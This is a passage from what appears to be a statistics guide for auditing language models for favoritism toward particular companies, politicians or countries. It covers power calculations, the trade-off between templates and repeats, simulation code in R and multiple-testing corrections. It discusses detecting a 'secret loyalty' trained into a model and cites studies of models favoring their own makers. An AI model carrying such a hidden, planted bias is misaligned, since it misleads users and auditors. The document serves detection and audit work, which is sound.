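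The 18 conditions vary the task, the model's role, the perspective from which the stereotype comes and the sentiment of the prompt, as well as the wording. Few auditors would accept a request to rate a company and a request to choose between two companies as wordings of one question. The score is also a raw endorsement rate, so shared shifts affect it in full. In the running example, a single randomly chosen template adds a standard deviation of 22 points to Northgate's yes rate but only 10 points to the difference between the companies. The ranking of the models is a fairer analogy for that difference, because all eight models received the same templates and stereotypes in each draw. A single template did much worse on the ranking too. But none of the three designs included repeats, so the comparison does not show how repeats would have performed.

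Messing compared ways of splitting a query budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key provides the true accuracy. Asking each question three times with a single prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a strategy that used estimated variances to decide whether to add questions, prompts or repeats. Questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, so the variance-guided strategy used all 200 available questions before adding prompts. A third strategy asked as many questions as possible once each, with one prompt. Its error was similar to that of the variance-guided strategy until the questions ran out, then stopped falling, and was about twice as large at larger budgets.

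Part of that last result is built into the comparison, because the third strategy could not use the additional money. Most of the early gain also came from new questions, which correspond to new scenarios in an audit, not new wordings. The finding on repeats is clearer in Messing's safety benchmark, where three prompts and three judge models without repeats reduced the projected standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of the original design. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5 percent.

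### When repeats are worth buying

Some audits have few admissible templates. Suppose the auditor can find only ten acceptable ways to ask the payroll question. With 40 repeats of each, or 800 queries, the standard error is 4.5 points. Using all 4,000 queries lowers it to 3.5, and no number of repeats can bring it below 3.2. The auditor may do better to use the remaining 3,200 queries on new scenarios, which would support a broader claim about the model.

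If a vendor's software uses exactly those ten prompts, they are the entire population, so sampling noise is the only source of error. With 4,000 queries, the standard error is 1.4 points. In an audit of one deployed prompt, the whole budget should go to repeats.

Expensive checking is another good reason to repeat each template more often, as the cost formula shows. A question about medical treatment or a territorial dispute may need an expert to confirm that every rewording is neutral. If a template took an hour to approve, it makes sense to get 30 or 100 answers per company from it.

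Repeats are also needed to measure the variance components, although the t-test works without them. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that two calls per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate of how much a judge model's verdicts depend on wording. In one control, all the supposedly different prompts were identical, so the true value was zero. With two calls per prompt, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041, and subtracting the expected sampling noise brought it to −0.005.

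Even an unbiased estimate of the gap variance can be imprecise. With 1,000 templates and two repeats, its standard error would be about 0.01, as large as the gap variance itself. It would be 0.005 with 200 templates and 10 repeats, and about 0.004 with 100 templates and 20 repeats. The last two designs have a somewhat larger standard error for favoritism than 2,000 templates would, at 1.6 and 1.7 points instead of 1.4, but they estimate the variance components well enough to plan the next audit, and the auditor has far fewer templates to write and check.

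### Reading answer probabilities directly

Sampling noise arises because the auditor sees a yes or a no and has to infer the probability behind it. Some models return the probabilities of their possible next tokens. If the answer is a single token, one call per company then gives the yes rate on that template without any sampling, and the variance of the estimate becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma_{WE}^2}{T}.$$

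In the running example, 49 templates and 98 calls would give a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as 4,000 sampled answers under the best split between templates and repeats. With 100 templates and 200 calls, the standard error would be 1.0 point. Auditors who can use this method therefore have no reason to pay for thousands of repeats.

The auditor has to add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes, such as "Yes" and "yes", and adjust for temperature. If the reported probabilities are for temperature 1 but the product runs at 0.5, the 73 percent yes rate in the earlier two-answer example becomes 88 percent.

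Longer answers are harder to handle because a model can recommend a company in many different sentences. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare 552 models without generating any text, by calculating token by token how probable each model makes a response chosen in advance. An auditor could score a fixed recommendation of Northgate in the same way, but this would give only the probability of that wording, not the total probability of a favorable answer.

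Direct scoring is impossible for many of the most widely used models. Gan and colleagues could run a token-probability check on only two of their eight models, because the closed models did not provide comparable probabilities. Direct scoring is also less useful for models that reason before answering, because the probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning, which is itself random. Reading the probability after a single chain of reasoning removes only the randomness of the last step, and the reasoning has often already determined the answer. Averaging over many chains requires the repeated queries that direct scoring would otherwise avoid.

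Turning off reasoning or forcing a one-word answer can change the behavior being audited. When Gan and colleagues required a fixed answer format, the answers agreed with those to the original prompts in only 61 percent of matched cases. Direct scoring is suitable only if the product itself asks for short answers or a check on a few templates shows that sampled answers give the same rates.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces sampling noise, but it hides the probability of each answer and can make wording matter more. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B, which was acting as a judge, from 1 to 0, disagreement between identical calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the variation due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. If a model answers yes 60 percent of the time to one wording and 40 percent to another, then at temperature zero it always answers yes to the first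 and no to the second, so the difference grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

### Giving some templates more repeats than others

All the designs so far give each template the same number of repeats. But answers vary more when the yes rate is close to one half, so an auditor could give those templates more repeats. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, makes the number of repeats proportional to the standard deviation of a template's answers, which minimizes the variance of the average over a fixed set of templates. A template with a yes rate of 50 percent has a standard deviation of 0.50 and one with a rate of 95 percent has 0.22, so the first would get 2.3 times as many repeats.

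The auditor doesn't know the yes rates in advance and has to spend some queries estimating them. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) begin with a short pilot that asks every question equally often, then divide the remaining attempts by Neyman's rule. A question that the model answers correctly every time in the pilot would appear to have no variance, so they use the results from all questions to correct each estimate. They tested the method on 107 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Compared with equal allocation, it reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8 percent at 8 attempts per question and by 33.6 percent at 64. Knowing the success rates exactly would have reduced it by about 60 percent.

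The gain would be much smaller in the running example. Suppose the templates' yes rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates, with a mean of one half and the spread given earlier. Most rates are then far enough from 0 and 100 percent that the templates have similar standard deviations. Neyman allocation would lower the sampling variance by only 2.4 percent, even if the auditor knew every rate exactly. Benchmarks benefit more because a model often answers many of the questions almost always right or almost always wrong. Neyman allocation also doesn't reduce wording-by-entity variance, which requires more templates. An auditor who uses it must still weight every template equally in the average, or the noisiest templates will count too heavily in the result.

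Saha and colleagues instead aim to minimize the largest error among the scores that a judge model gives to many prompt-response pairs. This calls for repeats in proportion to the variance rather than the standard deviation, so the template at 50 percent would get 5.3 times as many repeats as the one at 95 percent. Their algorithm first samples every pair equally, then repeatedly samples the pair whose score is least certain.

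In tests on 1,000 pairs, the algorithm needed about 50,000 queries to match the worst error of equal allocation with 100,000. This advantage disappeared with a poor choice of the setting that controls the length of the first phase. The method suits an auditor who will report each template separately, for example to find which of a company's deployed prompts favors Northgate most. It is not designed to estimate the average over templates. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judge models with different prices, which could help an auditor who pays to have models code free-text answers.

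### Estimating the spread across templates

An auditor may also want to know how favoritism varies across wordings. Even if the mean effect is five points, users who phrase the question in certain ways may face a bias of twenty. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates the distribution of a model's performance over a given set of templates, including its quantiles, and can also find the best template.

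PromptEval saves queries by using results from some templates and questions to improve the estimates for others, which is called borrowing strength. If a template has been tried on only a few questions, and those questions are also hard under other templates, a low score is weak evidence that the template is worse than the others. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* reports that on MMLU the method accurately estimated performance quantiles across 100 templates, using only as many queries as it takes to evaluate two templates in full.

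An audit with one scenario and two companies has few other results to borrow from, so the method would be more useful with many scenarios or entities. Its statistical model has to let a template's effect differ between entities. If the model assumed that a template shifts all entities equally, it would smooth away the variation that the auditor wants to see.

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose that an evaluation should use enough rewordings for both the mean score and its variance across rewordings to be within 0.01 of their true values with 90 percent probability. To find that number, they run a reference model on 100 rewordings of a benchmark, draw smaller samples from the results, and look for the smallest sample size that meets the standard. The number differed between benchmarks and between models. In the running example, estimating the mean favoritism effect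 to within one percentage point with the same probability would require about 270 templates, even if the auditor could read the answer probabilities directly.

Auditors can save money by using a cheap reference model. Lior and colleagues found that the number of rewordings needed for a small Llama model was a safe upper bound for a larger one. This is riskier in a favoritism audit. A small model's general sensitivity to wording may be a fair guide to that of a larger model in the same family, but if someone trained a loyalty into one of them, the other may not have that loyalty or respond to the wordings that bring it out.

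## Calculating power and the smallest detectable effect

With 100 templates and 20 repeats, the audit of Northgate has a standard error of 1.7 points. To calculate the audit's chance of detecting a five-point effect, the auditor combines the standard error with the number of templates and the significance level.

### The calculation step by step

The main analysis is a t-test on the template-level differences, so the power calculation has to describe that test. For 100 templates and 20 repeats, it goes as follows:

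1. Calculate the standard error from the variance formula. It is √0.0003 = 0.0173, or 1.73 points.
2. Count the degrees of freedom, *T* − 1 = 99.
3. Look up the critical value of *t* for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which is 1.984. The audit will report favoritism if the estimate is more than 1.984 standard errors from zero, or about 3.4 points.
4. Divide the effect worth detecting by the standard error. The result, $\lambda$, is 5/1.73 = 2.89.

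The power is then

$$\text{power} = \Pr\big(|t'_{T-1}(\lambda)| > t_{0.975,\,T-1}\big),$$

where $t'$ follows a noncentral t distribution, the distribution of the t statistic when the true effect is not zero. Here the power is 0.82. Statistical software does the last step. In R, the auditor enters the number of templates, the effect and the standard deviation of the differences, which is √0.03, or 17.3 points:

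```
power.t.test(n = 100, delta = 5, sd = 17.3, type = "paired")
```

The next table repeats the calculation for other ways of splitting 4,000 queries. Its last column gives the effect each design detects with 80 percent power.

| Templates | Repeats | Critical value | $\lambda$ for five points | Power for five points | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.96 | 3.49 | 94% | 4.0 points |
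| 200 | 10 | 1.97 | 3.16 | 88% | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 1.98 | 2.89 | 82% | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 43% | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2.26 | 1.44 | 25% | 10.9 points |

The design with 100 templates barely meets the usual standard of 80 percent power. With ten templates, the audit would miss a five-point effect three times out of four. Most of this loss of power comes from the larger standard error, but some comes from having only nine degrees of freedom. If the auditor knew the variance of the differences and could use the normal critical value of 1.96, the power would be 30 percent instead of 25.

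A power calculation is only as accurate as the variances used in it. UVA StatLab's *Mixed-effect models*, a chapter of a guide to power analysis, has an example with the same structure as a matched audit, with sites in place of templates. Researchers place old and new bug traps at ten sites, five of each type per site, and want to detect a three-gram difference in the catch. The power is 61 percent if the new trap's advantage is the same at every site, but falls to 43 percent if the advantage varies between sites with a standard deviation of 2.8 grams. In the audit, an auditor who ignored the wording-by-entity variance would calculate a power of 88 percent for ten templates and 200 repeats, when the true power is 25 percent.

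A one-sided test, which looks only for favoritism toward Northgate, would raise the power of the 100-template design from 82 to 89 percent. But the auditor would have to choose it before seeing any answers, and could not report a bias against Northgate. Testing at the stricter 1 percent significance level, which an auditor who tests many entities may need, would lower the power from 82 to 60 percent.

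### The smallest detectable effect

The same calculation in reverse gives the smallest detectable effect:

$$\Delta_{\min} \approx (t_{0.975,\,T-1} + t_{0.80,\,T-1}) \times \mathrm{SE}.$$

With many templates, the two t values are close to 1.96 and 0.84, so the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With ten templates, it is 3.15 standard errors. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in the stored memories of AI systems, uses the factor of 2.8 to explain a null result. With 172 paired comparisons, the study could reliably detect differences of about 0.033 or larger on its scale. It found a difference of 0.009 and estimates that detecting one that small would take 10 to 15 times as many comparisons.

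The figure also shows whether an audit could find effects of a realistic size. The 52 biases detected in *Biases in the Blind Spot* averaged 3.4 points, and the smallest came from experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections for multiple tests. The design with 100 templates would detect a 3.4-point effect about half the time, and even 2,000 templates with one repeat would detect it only two-thirds of the time.

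*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when power is low, the estimates that reach significance tend to exaggerate the true effect. With ten templates, an estimate typically has to reach 7.8 points to be significant, so if the true effect is five points, most audits that detect it will report a considerably larger one.

### Why more repeats cannot rescue ten templates

Psychologists face the same problem when people respond to a sample of stimuli, such as words or photographs. In 2014, Westfall, Kenny and Judd calculated the power of such experiments and found that with few stimuli, adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100 percent. The limit depends on how many stimuli there are and how much they vary. Conventional power calculations leave out this limit because they treat the stimuli as fixed.

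In an audit, the templates are the stimuli, and adding repeats cannot make up for having too few templates, just as adding participants cannot make up for having too few stimuli. With ten templates, the power to detect a five-point effect is 17 percent with 40 repeats, 25 percent with 200, and 29 percent with 2,000, which would take 40,000 queries. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at 29 percent. With 20 templates, power cannot exceed 56 percent. The auditor needs at least 34 templates to reach 80 percent power, however many repeats are run.

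Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, recommend drawing this relationship as a contour map, with the number of participants on one axis and the number of trials each completes on the other. Each line connects combinations that have equal power. Their formula has the same form as the audit's, with participants in place of templates and trials in place of repeats. An auditor can therefore use the paper's free online tool, entering a standard deviation of 10 points between templates and 63 within them.

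In all eight types of data that Baker and colleagues reanalyzed, responses varied more within participants than between them, so extra trials helped up to a point. In a gambling task in which people chose cards from good and bad decks, raising the number of choices per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200. Going from 40 to 100 choices brought little further benefit.

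The following combinations lie on the audit's contour for 80 percent power and a five-point effect:

| Repeats per company | Templates needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,290 | 2,580 |
| 5 | 285 | 2,850 |
| 10 | 159 | 3,180 |
| 20 | 97 | 3,880 |
| 40 | 65 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 46 | 9,200 |
| 200 | 40 | 16,000 |

Increasing the number of repeats from one to ten requires 600 more queries but means the auditor has over 1,100 fewer templates to write. Increasing it from 100 to 200 requires 6,800 more queries and reduces the number of templates by six.

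Some advice for AI evaluations favors more answers per question. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even test sets with several responses per item had too few for reliable comparisons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in which more samples per question lowered the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percent. In an audit with ten templates, going from 20 to 200 repeats would similarly lower it from 17.2 to 10.9 points. No number of repeats would bring it below 9.9 points, but an auditor who can write new templates can keep lowering it.

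### How many templates an effect requires

For a given number of repeats, the auditor can solve the formula for the number of templates:

$$T \approx \frac{7.85\,\left(2\sigma_{WE}^2 + 2\sigma_S^2/R\right)}{\Delta^2} + 2.$$

The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated from the unrounded values, and the 2 at the end roughly compensates for estimating the variance. With one repeat per company, the bracketed term is 0.41, so detecting a five-point effect requires about 1,290 templates. A one-point effect requires 25 times as many, about 32,200 templates and 64,400 queries. With 20 repeats, a one-point effect requires about 2,360 templates and 94,300 queries. Few auditors could write even 2,360 distinct ways to ask about a payroll shortlist, so an audit for very small effects would need many scenarios. Its calculation would then have to include the variance between scenarios.

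The bracket is the variance of the template-level differences. If the pilot has the same number of repeats as the planned audit, the auditor can therefore use the observed variance, $s_d^2$, without splitting it into wording-by-entity and sampling variance.

This is especially convenient with one repeat. The difference on a template is then 1 if only Northgate gets a yes, −1 if only Ellerby does, and 0 if the answers agree. Its variance is

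$$s_d^2 \approx q - \Delta^2,$$

where *q* is the share of templates on which the two answers differ, 41 percent in the running example. A pilot with 200 templates and 400 queries would estimate this share to within about seven percentage points. The auditor would then know that a five-point effect requires between 1,080 and 1,500 templates. A pilot with 400 queries is far too small to measure the wording-by-entity variance, but it is large enough to plan this design.

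The auditor could skip the pilot study. If the answers for the two companies were unrelated, they would differ on about half of the templates, and wording effects common to both companies can only lower that fraction. About 1,570 templates, or 3,140 queries, are therefore enough for 80 percent power unless the wordings that help one company tend to hurt the other. This assumes that the templates are independent draws and not near-copies.

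Data of this kind also suit McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no answers using only the pairs that differ. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used this test to calculate smallest detectable effects, but calculated its confidence intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which statisticians normally use for two independent groups. This may be one reason a third of the biases the study detected have intervals that include zero. An auditor should plan for the same analysis that will appear in the final report, including the intervals.

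### When the formula is not good enough

The formula assumes that the average of the template-level differences is roughly normally distributed. This is safe with 100 templates and yes rates near one half, but unsafe when nearly all the answers are the same.

Suppose the model's answer is yes for Northgate 4 percent of the time and for Ellerby 1 percent of the time, whatever the wording. With 100 templates and one repeat, the formula gives a power of about 27 percent. But the two answers would differ on only about five templates, and the exact McNemar test needs at least six templates where the answers differ in the same direction to reach significance, so its power is about 10 percent.

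The effect also changes near the ends of the scale, since a template with a yes rate of 98 percent for Ellerby can't add five points for Northgate. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On most tasks in a benchmark for AI agents, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each set of attempts its own success rate, fit the results better than an ordinary binomial model.

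Ratings with few levels cause a similar problem. If most ratings are already 10 out of 10, favoritism toward the target can barely raise them, and a pilot with a lower-rated question would give the wrong variance. Żatuchin argues that normal-theory formulas are also unsuitable for counts of the brands a model recommends, and simulates the comparison instead. In the simulation, comparing two single prompts that differ by a large amount had only 15 to 19 percent power with five runs each, and reaching 80 percent took 15 to 25 runs. These figures replace earlier ones that no code in the project's repositories had produced, so auditors should publish the code for a power analysis along with the result.

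The formula still works if the auditor counts refusals as unfavorable answers. Discarding them leaves uneven numbers of answers, which reduces power even when the total stays the same. If every template had 30 answers about Northgate and 10 about Ellerby, instead of 20 about each, the power of the 100-template audit would fall from 82 to 73 percent.

### Simulating the audit

An auditor who doubts the formula can simulate the audit. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, describe the principle: generate artificial data that contain the effect, analyze them, and count how often the result is significant. They note that the formula from Westfall and colleagues covers only designs with two conditions, which is enough for one target and one control but not for more complicated audits. For an audit with yes-or-no answers, the procedure is:

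1. Choose the number of templates and repeats, the effect, and the variances. In a logistic mixed model, these are on the log-odds scale.
2. For every template, draw one random shift that both companies share and a separate one for each company.
3. Add the shifts to each company's average log-odds and convert the sums to yes rates.
4. Draw the planned number of answers at those rates. If refusals or missing answers are likely, add them at the rates seen in the pilot.
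5. Run the planned analysis and record whether it finds a significant effect.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.
7. Set the effect to zero and run everything again. About 5 percent of the results should now be significant.

In R, steps 2 to 6 take a few lines if the planned analysis is the t-test:

```
one_audit <- function(n_templates = 100, n_repeats = 20, effect = 0.25,
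                      sd_wording = 1.05, sd_entity = 0.34) {
  wording <- rnorm(n_templates, 0, sd_wording)
  target  <- plogis( effect/2 + wording + rnorm(n_templates, 0, sd_entity))
  control <- plogis(-effect/2 + wording + rnorm(n_templates, 0, sd_entity))
  gap <- (rbinom(n_templates, n_repeats, target) -
          rbinom(n_templates, n_repeats, control)) / n_repeats
  t.test(gap)$p.value < 0.05
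}
mean(replicate(10000, one_audit()))
```

The values in the first two lines approximately reproduce the running example on the log-odds scale. The conversion is easy to get wrong because the probability for an average case is not the average probability over all cases, as Pargent, Koch and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Tutorial on Tailored Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Experimental Designs*. In their example, an average radiologist with correct advice diagnoses an average scan correctly 95 percent of the time, but the rate over all radiologists and scans is 93.8 percent.

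Yes rates of 52.5 and 47.5 percent differ by five points, or 0.20 in log-odds. An auditor who entered 0.20 as the effect would simulate average favoritism of only about four points, because the same shift in log-odds changes the yes rate less on templates whose rates are far from 50 percent. Simulating an average of five points requires a log-odds difference of 0.25, which produces a gap of about 6.2 points on a template with an average yes rate of 50 percent.

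If the planned analysis is a logistic mixed model, the auditor can replace the t-test with a call to `glmer`, the lme4 function that fits such models. Another option is the ready-made package simr, which can build a model from variances the user supplies and simulate its power. Kumle and colleagues recommend both simr and mixedpower, which is faster but less flexible. According to a comparison of R packages by Pargent and colleagues, glmmrBase and simglm also support logistic mixed models, and simglm can simulate missing data. None of the packages for these models can plan for a confidence interval of a given width, so that requires custom code like the code above.

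A package's critical value can be too lenient when there are few templates. The mixedpower package compares the test statistic with a user-set threshold, and Kumle and colleagues use 2. With ten templates the correct value is 2.26, and a threshold of 2 would produce false positives about 8 percent of the time instead of 5. The simulation with a zero effect would reveal the excess.

The estimated power also has random error of its own. With *S* simulated audits and a true power of *p*, its standard error is

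$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}.$$

When power is 80 percent, estimating it with 1,000 simulations gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, which *A power analysis framework*, a 2025 guide to experiments on controlling disease-carrying insects, considers precise enough. The margin is 0.8 points with 10,000 simulations and 8 points with 100. UVA StatLab's guide uses 100 simulations to save time, and one of its power estimates, 37 percent, has an interval from 28 to 47 percent. For the bug traps, 100 simulations gave an estimate of 65 percent, and the formula gave 61 percent.

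Fitting mixed models thousands of times can be slow. In an example by Kumle and colleagues, simr took 23 minutes to run 1,000 simulations of an experiment with 2,000 answers. The t-test is much faster, so an auditor can use it to compare many designs and reserve the mixed model for the final choice.

### Planning with uncertain variances

Even a precise simulation gives the wrong power if its variances are wrong. The better of the pilots described earlier, with 25 templates and 40 repeats, gave a range of 0.002 to 0.029 for the variance of the gap. The table shows how this range affects the power to detect a five-point gap with 4,000 queries.

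| Design | Gap variance 0.002 | Gap variance 0.01 | Gap variance 0.029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 templates, 1 repeat | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| 200 templates, 10 repeats | 93% | 88% | 76% |
| 100 templates, 20 repeats | 92% | 82% | 61% |
| 10 templates, 200 repeats | 61% | 25% | 13% |

Power, like the standard error, is less sensitive to a wrong guess when there are many templates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding a margin for uncertainty in the pilot. To have 80 percent power even at the upper end of the range, the auditor would need 156 templates with 20 repeats, or 6,240 queries. With ten repeats, the auditor would need 219 templates but only 4,380 queries. To get this protection with at most 4,000 queries, the auditor would therefore need more than 200 templates and fewer than ten repeats.

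Using variances from another question is risky even if its average result is similar. NIST describes two sets of benchmark tasks, one on reading tables and one on logical fallacies, where models averaged about 83 percent. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their scores varied more across the table questions. Two audits with such different variances would need different numbers of templates and repeats.

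A Bayesian model accounts for uncertainty about the variances more fully than a range does. The auditor starts with a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for each variance, and updates it with the pilot's answers. The software then draws thousands of plausible combinations of values from the resulting posterior distribution. Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES to fit such models to the results of AI evaluations, but an auditor can also use its output for planning by taking a new combination of variances from the posterior for each simulated audit. The share of significant results is then the power averaged over the uncertainty that remains after the pilot. The auditor should also report how often the power falls below 80 percent, because the average can be high even when there is a substantial risk of a weak audit.

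The prior matters most when the pilot is small. Several models in *HiBayES* use a prior under which standard deviations are typically around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. That may suit the benchmarks in the paper, but the company-specific shifts in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.34, and the prior gives values that large a probability of less than one in 1,000. A small pilot would have too little data to outweigh this prior, so the auditor would underestimate the variance and overestimate power. A prior five times as wide, which the paper uses for differences between agent tasks, puts about half of its probability above 0.34.

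### A study that disclosed its low power

Few studies of prompt effects report how large an effect they could have missed. One that does is *The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026), which tests whether incidental text in a code-generation prompt, such as a team name or a remark about speed, changes which algorithm a model chooses when several would work. It covers 46,535 runs with 11 tasks and 15 model configurations, and counts a shift of more than 15 percentage points as an effect.

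The study has many runs in total, but a typical combination of task and cue has only 35. Narula and colleagues calculated that comparing two groups of that size would detect a 15-point shift 25 percent of the time if the algorithm's baseline rate was 50 percent, and 39 percent of the time if it was 10 or 90 percent. With 40 runs per group, these figures rose to 28 and 44 percent. The researchers state that the study is underpowered near its own threshold and that readers should interpret null results there with caution. By the same method, with a baseline of 50 percent, 35 runs per group would give 80 percent power only for a shift of about 31 points. Detecting a 15-point shift with the same power would take about 170 runs per group.

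These figures are approximate, because the calculation assumes that all 35 runs are independent. Twenty-five of the runs come from just five models, each run five times at temperature zero, and in 79 percent of such sets of repeats every answer had the same label. The runs therefore contain less information about models in general than the calculation assumes. The calculation also doesn't account for models being matched across cues, and doing so would increase power.

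In the results for individual models, which have five repeats, one changed answer moves a rate by 20 points, which exceeds the threshold. Identical prompts produced more than one type of algorithm in 16.5 percent of cases, so chance may explain some of the shifts that the study attributes to neutral cues such as team names. Chance does not explain the largest effects. When Narula and colleagues repeated a tree-traversal task 20 times with two of the models, all 40 answers used recursion if the prompt emphasized readability and none did if it emphasized saving memory.

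## Planning for many candidate entities at once

Auditors often have a list of possible principals instead of one suspect. Suppose an auditor wants to check all 100 companies that sell payroll services to cities. Repeating the 4,000-query Northgate audit for each one would take 400,000 queries, but a joint audit takes far fewer because the companies can share templates and serve as one another's controls.

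### Shared templates and pooled controls

The auditor should use every template with every company, so that the wording variance cancels in any comparison on the list. If the auditor compares Northgate with the average of *J* controls, averaging divides the controls' share of the remaining variance by *J*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \left(1+\frac{1}{J}\right)\left(\frac{\sigma_{WE}^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{TR}\right).$$

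With one control, the first factor is 2, as in the earlier formula. With 20 controls it is 1.05, and the standard error for 100 templates and 20 repeats falls from 1.7 to 1.3 points. More controls would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from Northgate's own answers. If each company had a different set of 100 templates, the wording variance would return and the standard error would be 2.5 points.

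Asking about each of 20 controls as often as about Northgate would take 42,000 queries. For each template, an auditor with only one target can instead collect 20 answers about Northgate and one about each of the 20 controls. This takes the same 4,000 queries as before and gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The result also no longer depends on how the model treats Ellerby.

If the auditor suspects every company on the list equally, each one can be a control for the others. For 21 companies, this design needs about a quarter of the queries that 21 separate pairs of target and control would need for the same precision.

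Sharing each template among more companies also lowers the best number of repeats, because it spreads the template's cost over more queries. If a template costs as much as 50 queries, the earlier cost formula recommends about 32 repeats for two companies and 4 or 5 for 100 companies, a reduction by a factor of √50. If an expert charges as much as 500 queries cost to check a template, the recommended number of repeats falls from 100 to 14. The 100-company audit below uses five repeats.

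### The price of testing 100 companies

If the model favored none of the 100 companies, tests at the 5 percent level would still produce about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each company has to pass at 0.05 percent. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent or less, but an estimate now has to be about 3.48 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. For 80 percent power, the number of queries per company grows by a factor of

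$$\frac{(3.48+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2} \approx 2.4.$$

Detecting a five-point effect takes 145 templates without the correction and 346 with it. That is 725 queries per company without the correction and 1,730 with it, or 72,500 and 173,000 across all 100 companies. An auditor who applied the correction but kept to 145 templates would have only 24 percent power. The factor by which the correction increases the number of templates grows slowly with the length of the list, from 1.7 for ten companies to 3.1 for a thousand.

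*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which applies the full Bonferroni correction to the smallest *p*-value and a weaker one to each that follows. It protects against false positives as well as the standard Bonferroni correction does and is never less powerful. The study asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 shared templates. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favorably than the comparison predicted. All four corrected *p*-values were below 0.00001, so the correction did not change the conclusion.

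Auditors who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. Martorell and colleagues did this in *PowerBench* with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which relaxes the threshold as more tests give small *p*-values. If the model favored ten of the 100 companies by five points each, the audit would need about 1.75 times the uncorrected number of queries instead of 2.4 times. If the model favored only one company, as expected with a secret loyalty, the multiplier would stay close to 2.4.

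Screening the companies first saves more queries. The auditor could test all 100 companies with 120 templates, keep the ten with the highest estimates, and then test those ten against ten randomly chosen others on 330 new templates, with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The second round needs new templates because some companies will have reached the top ten partly because the first templates happened to favor them. The two rounds take 93,000 queries and together have about 80 percent power for a single favored company, but the auditor has to write about 100 more templates than for the one-stage audit.

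### Ordinary entities differ too

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) show in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* that it is unrealistic to assume, as these calculations do, that a model without favoritism treats all companies alike. They tested 16 models with downloadable weights on prompts about 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies, in English, Russian and Chinese. Each type of entity had four tasks, such as judging a country's credibility or a company's financial risk, and each task had about 1,000 templates. With four prompt formulations, the audit produced 1.9 billion data points.

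GPT-5.1 wrote the templates so that the text alone determined the right answer. In one, a country announces an ambitious plan, but partners check its funding claims and find them unsupported. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any change in the model's answer must come from the name. The researchers read the label probabilities directly, which removed sampling noise.

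They gave each label a number, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible", and used the probabilities to calculate the expected value, $s(e,t)$, for entity *e* on template *t*. The normalized score is

$$\delta(e,t)=\frac{s(e,t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over all entities on that template. An entity's bias score is the average of $\delta$ over the templates, and zero means that the models treat it like the average entity of its type.

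Subtracting $\mu_t$ removes any effect of a template that is shared by all countries, as a pool of controls would. Dividing by $\sigma_t$ makes tasks with different labels comparable, but it hides the size of the effect, so a template on which countries hardly differ counts as much as one on which they differ a great deal. We therefore can't tell from Sweden's score of 0.62 how often its name would change a decision.

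| Type | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern (+0.55), Alexei Navalny (+0.50) | Donald Trump (−0.87), Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63) |
| Countries | Sweden (+0.62), Denmark (+0.60) | North Korea (−1.26), Gaza Strip (−1.01) |
| Companies | Google (+0.82), Microsoft (+0.69) | PDVSA (−0.59), Zimbabwe Defence Industries (−0.54) |

Centrist and left-leaning politicians scored higher on average than right-wing ones, and women scored higher than men. Western industrialized countries averaged 0.28 and the Global South averaged −0.05. Larger models had stronger biases, and models trained to follow instructions had weaker ones. Prompting in Russian or Chinese weakened the biases but did not reverse the preference for Western countries.

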